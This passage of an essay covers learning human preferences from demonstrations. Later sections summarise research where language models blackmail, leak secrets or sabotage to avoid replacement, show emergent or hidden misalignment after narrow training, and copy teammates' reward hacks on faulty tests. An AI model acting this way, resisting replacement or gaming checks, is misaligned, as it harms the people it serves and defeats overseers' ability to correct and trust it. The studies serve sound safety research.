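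In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the software treated a biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions about their values could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. The software took this as evidence that the larger reward was worth little to them.

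The software inferred preferences much better when its model of the person included their bias. In many cases it was enough to include the type of bias without its strength. Some biases even made people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, the software had to identify which of four sets of preferences a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour supplied less than 1% of the information needed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour supplied about half of the information, but only when the software's model included their short-sightedness.

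In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a worrying result about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recordings and any assumed model of the person, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like, yet whose reward the software would get badly wrong. But this person has to be unusual in precisely the actions that were recorded, which seems unlikely in practice.

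The good news is that under certain conditions the average squared error in the reward is at most

(2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the assumed model, and *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving *D* therefore halves the bound. The main condition is roughly that raising a reward shouldn't make an action less attractive at first and more attractive later. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers brought the assumed model closer to how people really played, the inferred reward steadily improved.

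This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The theorem also assumes that just one reward function fits the behaviour best, which sets aside all the ambiguities described in the previous sections. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of error because functions that are close together can recommend opposite behaviour. They instead compare how reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild mistakes in modelling the person can cause very large errors in the reward.

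The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore seems half right. Modest assumptions about human error clearly help when they identify the right kind of error, even without a perfect theory of human psychology. But assuming the wrong kind can be worse than inferring nothing, and the recordings may not reveal the mistake. Hong and colleagues similarly note that their own theorem could lead someone to trust a very bad inference if its conditions didn't hold.

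### Choices people would disown

In the essay *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to the theory of revealed preference because people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect another option to leave them better off. Sen later gave the example of a polite guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. These choices look inconsistent in a model that only compares having an apple with having nothing, but the guest is consistently following a rule of manners.

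Choices can mislead in more ordinary ways too. Suppose the traveller always flies with the same airline. Any of these could be the reason:

- They like it better than the others.
- They picked it years ago and haven't thought about it since.
- Their employer has a contract with it.
- They don't know that a cheaper airline has started flying the route.
- They keep chasing loyalty points, although they have resolved to stop.

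An agent that kept booking this airline would please the traveller in the first case and obey the employer in the third. In the other cases, the traveller might well prefer to hear about the alternatives. In the case of the loyalty points, the agent would be automating a habit that the traveller is trying to break. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a person who fails to achieve something achievable did not necessarily want to fail.

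Ignorance is especially easy to mistake for preference because a recording doesn't show which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the product in the flashier package because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot learns the opposite of the true reward. A traveller who never scrolled to the second page of results may similarly appear to have rejected every flight on it.

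Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would apply even to a well-informed person with no bad habits. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement that it is better, and that a person can have one of these without the others. A recording is direct evidence only of the disposition. It shows the traveller with the loyalty points choosing an airline, but does not directly show that they judge that airline to be worse.

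They also argue that people sometimes have no settled preference to discover. Someone deciding between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equally good, and still have to choose. Software that fits a reward function to their choice will assign a number to each option. Those numbers will imply a rate at which the person trades freedom for income, which the software will have made up if the person never worked one out.

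Promises cause another difficulty. A standard reward function scores each action according to the current situation. Suppose the traveller takes a slow train because they promised last week to meet a colleague on it. Unless the agent's description of the situation includes that promise, the agent can only conclude that the traveller likes slow trains.

### What successful recordings leave out

People's values also show in what they refuse to do, but recordings contain very little of this. People demonstrating a task usually record it going well, and the recordings behind *Work2Skill*, for example, were all successful. Refusing often ends the task, so a collection of finished tasks will tend to leave refusals out. If a travel site requires a passport scan and the traveller closes the page in disgust, they will probably abandon the recording, and nobody will turn it into a skill.

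Skalse and colleagues show that recordings of someone who always chooses well limit what the reward function can be in the situations that person reached. In situations the person never entered, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there look better than what the person did. This sets an upper limit on the reward but no lower limit, so the agent can infer that the person saw no advantage in a course of action, but it can't tell whether they were indifferent or appalled.

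The noisy model does little better when a refusal has never been costly. Suppose a travel site offers £30 off to anyone who ticks a box claiming to be a student. The traveller isn't a student, and leaves the box empty in all 50 of their recorded bookings. If a pound is worth 0.02 to them, the discount is worth 0.6. Compare two explanations. One is that the traveller would never lie for money. The other is that lying costs them 5, so they would do it for anything over £250. Someone of the second kind would tick the box with a probability of

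exp(0.6 − 5) / (1 + exp(0.6 − 5)) = 0.012,

and would leave it empty 50 times in a row with a probability of 0.54. The 50 honest bookings therefore favour the honest explanation by less than 2 to 1. Then the traveller asks the agent to book a long trip on which the student discount is £400. Under the second explanation, the probability of ticking the box is now 0.95.

Even this assumes that the traveller noticed the box. If they didn't, the bookings are no evidence about their honesty, just as an intact vase is no evidence of care if nobody walked near it.

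### What a language model already knows about people

A person watching would assume that the traveller doesn't want to be late or to commit fraud. A language model would draw the same conclusions, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves, regret their mistakes and criticise each other's conduct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this training may give models an approximate grasp of concepts such as helpfulness, which the researchers consider hard to learn from decisions alone. In 2024 they thought models were too weak at combining concepts to serve by themselves as accounts of human thinking, but models have since become far better at reasoning.

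Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent needs assumptions it can't get from observing behaviour. A language model gets them from text, which goes a long way towards solving the problem in practice. It can also identify things people commonly refuse to do, which no recording contains, and recognise familiar weaknesses such as chasing loyalty points.

But the model's knowledge is mostly about people in general. Suppose 80% of travellers who book flights like this traveller's do it to avoid stops and 20% do it to arrive early. A well-informed model would favour the first explanation by 4 to 1. If every booking fits both explanations equally well, the odds will still be 4 to 1 after a hundred bookings. The agent will be wrong about one in five of these travellers, and a more accurate picture of the average traveller will only make that mistake look more reasonable. The travellers it gets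 wrong can't correct it just by continuing to book flights as they always have.

A model is more likely to misread people whose reasons are uncommon or seldom written about. Someone who avoids stopovers because crowded airports make them panic, for example, would be unhappy with a direct flight from the country's busiest airport. Culture also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A model that had learned mainly from one group's explanations could misjudge the other group's motives and mistake a considered choice for an error.

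General knowledge about people is most likely to mislead an agent about what a particular user refuses to do. Suppose a traveller doesn't fly on Saturdays for religious reasons. All their recorded trips were for work and so fell on weekdays, which an ordinary working week would explain. The agent's general knowledge includes the fact that some people keep a Sabbath, but most people don't, and nothing in the recordings suggests that this traveller does. When they ask for the cheapest flight home from a conference that ends on a Friday night, the agent books one for Saturday morning.

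## What language models learn from examples of good and bad conduct

Developers who try to give a language model good values can't show it every situation in which those values matter, a difficulty like the one behind the Saturday flight. Their demonstrations are written examples of an assistant behaving well, often produced by another language model. Developers train on thousands of these examples at a time, and the examples usually reflect a company's values rather than a single user's.

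Experiments that train language models on examples of good and bad conduct are informative because much of this training is behavioural cloning and the researchers control what the model sees. They can keep the examples the same and change the explanation that comes with them, or keep the situations the same and change the conduct, and then test the model on something unrelated. That is hard to do with a real user, whose reasons nobody knows for certain. However, these experiments can't establish whether an agent would work out what our traveller wants.

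### Two values from the same examples

AI companies write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They usually then train the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the document. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that these conversations can leave unclear what the model should learn, since many different principles could produce the same replies. They therefore first train the model on synthetic documents about what the spec requires and why, before it sees the conversations. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, these documents include memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.

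Li and colleagues first tested this on a deliberately trivial case. They prepared a set of chats in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they value American things, or because they just like cream cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same chats.

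The two models learned different values from chats that were only about cheese. The first consistently preferred more affordable items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Like the traveller's bookings, the cheese chats fitted both explanations about equally well, so only the documents could favour one over the other. Still, models trained on the documents but not the chats applied the value less well to new subjects. A plausible reason is that the documents tie the value to the cheese, so a model that comes to prefer cream cheese has some evidence that it holds the value too. The Decoder adds that the documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

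This suggests that an explanation could teach the agent what more bookings can't. If the agent first learned that the traveller books early flights to avoid keeping people waiting, the same bookings could teach it to value punctuality instead of direct flights. But a false explanation might influence the agent just as much. Both of Li and colleagues' models fitted the cheese chats, so nobody could have told from the chats which model had learned the intended value.

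### What an explanation adds to a rule

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The training examples were single exchanges in ordinary chat, so the model had to apply what it learned in a very different setting. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can undermine good judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

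When the researchers trained on documents and then on examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The rates were 48% and 14% after training only on examples that included the assistant's reasoning. Adding the documents helped at every amount of data tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. With enough data, though, examples that included reasoning did about as well on their own for Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought its rate close to zero. Enough examples may therefore convey a principle without separate documents if they include the reasons.

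The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third expanded them into many detailed subrules. The explanations and the subrules both reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the sort of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent.

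| Content of the spec | Misused rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Misused rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and the values behind them | 2% | 0% |

"Arrive before noon" is a bare rule in this sense, and an agent that knew why the rule existed would have reason to drop it when the meeting moves. These experiments support this only indirectly, because they covered one kind of misconduct and taught the explanations through training, whereas an agent would normally read them in a skill.

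### Examples that include the reasons

Anthropic has more directly compared examples of correct actions with and without ethical reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved harmfully in 22% of runs across three tests that gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated scenarios with a similar structure and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing harmful. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

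The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions. The best set of instructions told the assistant to think carefully about its role, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid deception. The assistant still did the right thing in the new transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these transcripts, with the instructions removed, lowered the rate to about 3%.

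These were not the original transcripts with reasons added, so other differences between the responses could have contributed. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the result, because the pattern was much the same when the researchers limited each of the compared sets to 8,000 transcripts.

A third kind of example, in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, was more efficient still. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number and discusses what the operators would need to know first. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice produced as much improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

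| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical deliberation | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Most of the benefit of the advice came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to better fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misconduct.

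Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had learned what to do in a familiar dilemma without fully learning what was wrong with the alternative. An agent that learns by watching a user book flights can fail in a similar way, repeating the booking it was shown but choosing the wrong flight in a new case.

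A silent screen recording resembles the first set of transcripts because it shows the right actions without the deliberation. The comparison suggests that leaving out the deliberation is a serious loss, even when the demonstrator always acts well. The comparison doesn't show that the model acts for the reasons it gives, because those reasons were part of the replies it trained on, and a clone would learn to write them whether or not they guided its choice. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct, and they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

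### When narrow examples teach too much

Sonnet 4 learned too little from the correct transcripts, but models have learned far more from other examples than those examples showed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, known as emergent misalignment.

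Wang and colleagues got the same result by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on bad car advice to list ten ways to make money quickly, and it put robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not have this effect.

How often researchers observe this depends on which questions they ask. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is somewhat reassuring for programming by demonstration, since users' recordings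 also come from people.

One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who produced them. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning may be careless or malicious, and a malicious person would also give bad answers to other questions. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. On this view, the model does something like inverse reinforcement learning, but the character it infers from the behaviour is much more broadly malicious than the examples require.

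An earlier control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this view. They trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf's own results are mixed. In a model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf identified internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and blocked them throughout training on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Nadaf also found that models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers no more often than those trained on the educational version (1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0%).

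*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as still contested, but the learner's starting point seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training predicted how aligned its answers would be afterward. Two agents could therefore watch the same user and form different ideas of what that user is like.

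### Changing the lesson with one sentence

Developers can also change what a model learns by adding a sentence to the examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

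The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. The cloning loss on that choice is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, which leaves almost nothing to correct. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model should still learn to use them.

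A user's circumstances could play the same role. An agent that knows a traveller's employer requires direct flights has less reason to assume the traveller prefers them.

Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model trained to express harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more likely to give misaligned answers to other questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The assistant expressed these tastes as its own, so the result may not apply to an agent that stores a user's tastes as facts about the user. But it is a reason to be careful about training a model directly on the choices of someone with unusual preferences.

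A benign explanation for bad examples can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added wording about preparing class materials, which resembled the training requests, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

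Mixing in good examples had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% normal recipes. The model's answers were harmless when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when it was a fishing trip. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment completely, but Dubiński and colleagues still found traces after 10,000 when they made the test resemble the original code. The rate was only 0.41%, but that was about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

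A company that trained an agent on recordings of its accountants' work could face the same problem. Suppose one accountant follows every procedure except with invoices from a friend's firm. An agent trained on those recordings might pass any test that didn't include the friend's firm, and then relax its checks for that firm or others like it.

### Rewarding good traits in one subject

If bad conduct in one subject can spread to others, good conduct might too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OpenAI using rewards instead of demonstrations. The model wrote its own replies to realistic conversations, and training rewarded replies that showed traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the rest was standard.

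The new model did better than a model given only the same amount of standard training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on 3. In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

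In the most useful comparison for our question, the researchers kept the conversations the same and changed the reward. When they rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. It improved significantly on seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits. The conversations alone did not teach the values; the model also needed feedback about what counted as a good reply, which a recording does not contain.

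The training also made the model more cautious, raising its refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, though, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

This is encouraging for qualities such as honesty, which people recognize in both a doctor's advice and a programmer's work, but it is weaker evidence about an individual's values. A model has read about countless people who are honest in many areas of life, so it can generalize towards a familiar kind of character. It has no comparable knowledge of how the traveller weighs money against punctuality. Jagadeesh and colleagues also say that their traits are not meant to settle which values AI should have. The developers chose the traits and wrote the criteria, whereas an agent watching a user would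 have to discover both.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from examples without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could read their teammates' work. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a passing score. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to get around a test and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

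Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they had picked up the strategy and not just the text. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

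Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show the agent a method that works. There is evidence for both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval mattered, but copying was still common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them cheated.

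The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread, in which agents searching a shared library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs that a checker had accepted.

In the same way, a user's demonstration can teach a method and imply that it is permitted. If an employee skips a required approval while recording a task, the recording shows how to finish without it and suggests that skipping it is acceptable. The guidelines in *Work2Skill* try to separate the method from the permission, but Vaid's results suggest that written guidance may not be enough, since most of the agents followed the example despite having a rule against cheating.

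The habit also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though they saw no teammate's work there, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the difference disappeared. A skill is also a set of notes for a fresh agent, so good or bad habits learned from a recording may fade in the same way.

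## Adding explanation, questions and tests to a demonstration

A user who records a skill can't change how developers trained the model, but can add some of what the recording lacks. The traveller could explain the choice of flight B while making it, book the flight in a way meant to teach the agent, answer the agent's questions, or test what the agent has learned before relying on it.

### Saying why

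Both companies ask users for more than a recording. Anthropic recommends narration because the screen alone doesn't reveal why someone skips a step. OpenAI suggests telling Codex the goal before recording, then refining the skill by pointing out "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions and decision points. Both companies thus more or less acknowledge that a recording is incomplete, and they assume that users know their own reasons.

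Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their own choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgements, and that they base their explanations on theories about what ought to have mattered. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people often do much better than this suggests. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

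The researchers also showed each person's choices to someone else, who could earn money by describing that person's weights accurately. These observers described the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices did. This is a good argument for narration, because an agent that watches recordings is in the observers' position.

The experiment made introspection easy, though. Participants had a list of the nine attributes, and nothing outside the list distinguished the options. The traveller, by contrast, would have to remember to mention the meeting, which isn't on the travel site. About half of the people choosing homes also relied on a single attribute, which is simple to report. Without the people who did this, the average correlations were slightly lower, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

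People's statements also have to be specific enough to use. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity in AI responses, and had then scored 29,347 responses. People who cared more about a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on measures of it computed from the text. Concrete requests were more informative about concrete features such as length. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, whereas their ranking of the abstract qualities did not predict the weight they gave length.

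A traveller who says only "I care about being considerate" leaves the agent to work out which flights are considerate. "I want to land before noon" is easier to apply, but the agent can't tell from it when to drop the rule. The most useful narration would include both the value and the rule, for example "I'm taking the one that lands at 11:00 because the meeting is at 12:30 and I hate keeping people waiting."

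### Combining words with a demonstration

Narration can be ambiguous too. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm along a curved path and says "Stay away", the words don't specify what to avoid, and the path alone could have many explanations. They give a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path differs from the shortest one mainly in bending around the laptop, the model can infer that the person meant the laptop.

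The language model then marks which parts of the robot's situation matter for the clarified instruction. Training combines two losses:

*L* = *L*(demonstrations) + λ*L*(irrelevant details).

The first term is the usual maximum-entropy loss, which falls as the learned reward makes the demonstrations more probable. For the second, the software randomly changes a detail marked irrelevant, such as the table's position, and penalizes the reward function if its score changes. The constant λ weights this penalty. For the flights, an explanation about the meeting would mark the arrival time as relevant and the airline as irrelevant, so the agent would have less reason to attribute the choice of flight B to the airline.

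This method did up to 15% better than an earlier one that used language only as an additional input, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the details marked irrelevant, but that worked poorly when a language model had marked them, since a single mistake could remove something the robot needed. An agent should probably treat narration as strong evidence about what matters, without assuming that everything the user left out is irrelevant.

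When instructions were ambiguous, the language model's suggestions included the right clarification 76.4% of the time, but the test covered only six simple preferences, each about distance from one object. If a person tells the robot "Stay away," clarification identifies what to avoid, such as a laptop, but not whether the person is worried about spilling coffee on it or bumping into it.

Explanations depend more than demonstrations on the teacher and learner perceiving the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a teaching game to study this and found that mismatched perceptions harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. If the traveller says "that one's too tight" while looking at a calendar the agent can't see, the comment may mislead the agent, but the booking still shows which flight the traveller chose.

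### Showing instead of just doing

People also behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. A cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care so the beginner notices that raw meat is a hazard. This example comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which reports two experiments testing the difference, with 60 participants each.

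In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. Those showing a partner where the reward was tended to take paths that ruled out the other goals, even though reaching the goal would have identified it. In the second, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a reward. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, and participants knew which. Half just did the task, while the other half knew that someone would watch them and then apply what they saw to another grid.

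People doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it visited a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. They did not earn significantly fewer points, because walking on safe tiles lost them no points. When Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' paths, even though the algorithm treats every path as coming from someone just doing the task.

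Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations in a demonstration carry meaning when both sides understand that the actor intends to convey something. Recording software may discard these signals. BrowserBC, for example, filters out idle waits and repeated attempts. Anthropic's guide also discourages this kind of teaching by telling users to do the task as they normally would. That advice is sensible for teaching steps, but a traveller who wanted to convey a reason would do better to record a less typical booking. If they chose an early flight with a stop instead of a direct flight that landed too late, the agent could no longer attribute their choices to a dislike of stops.

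### A game in which only one player knows the score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a theory of why people should teach. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities by watching the human. It should help satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them as its own. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee.

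In the paper's small example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Before watching, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Someone who was simply doing the task would make two staples. A robot that expects people to do this would conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each.

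| What the human makes | Value of the human's items | What the robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Giving up 0.02 in the demonstration gains the human 4.10 from what the robot does afterwards. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 whatever θ is, so making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55.

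The traveller's choice of what to record has the same structure. A slightly worse flight in one recording, or a booking abandoned before payment, might matter very little compared with a year of bookings based on the wrong reason.

### When the agent expects a lesson

If people are teaching, an agent could learn more by assuming that they are. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching which path a person takes. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking uses each half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

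Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking calculates the probability that the grass is allowed as

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

A robot that assumes it is watching a teacher gives zero probability to the grass being allowed, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were. If the person wasn't teaching, the robot has become certain from very weak evidence.

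Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakes someone just doing the task for a teacher never does better than one that makes the opposite mistake and interprets a teacher literally. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task, because the teacher has adapted their behaviour to that robot. A literal robot is also the best possible match for someone who is just doing the task, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that person. The result holds for any game in which the human and the robot share a payoff.

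They then tested both robots on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Unexpectedly, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly better even from people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The model of a teacher fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When they simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed, but this explained only part of the gap.

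An agent that expected the traveller to be teaching could conclude that they don't care about arrival times because they didn't sort the flights that way. But the traveller may not have thought of it. It therefore seems best for users to teach if they can, and for agents not to assume that they are teaching. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, warns of a more extreme case, in which the human uses actions purely as signals. The human and robot can learn as well as possible if they share a code, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the human meant them.

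Theorists have also made the human in the game more realistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve the game that no longer requires a perfectly rational human. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a human who makes mistakes, and drops the assumption that this person knows what the robot currently believes. A good teacher needs that information to decide what to show next. In the paper's algorithm, the human estimates the robot's beliefs by keeping 100 guesses and giving more weight to those that fit the robot's actions.

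In two small simulated worlds, this led to better alignment than three earlier methods. When the simulated human acted too randomly, the robot never settled on the right values. A nearly perfect human also taught less well than a moderately rational one, which Li and colleagues attribute to a lack of instructive actions. No real people took part, so the results show only that the algorithm works with humans who behave as it assumes. They do suggest that readable skills would help, because users can look up what the agent believes instead of guessing.

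### Asking about the case that matters

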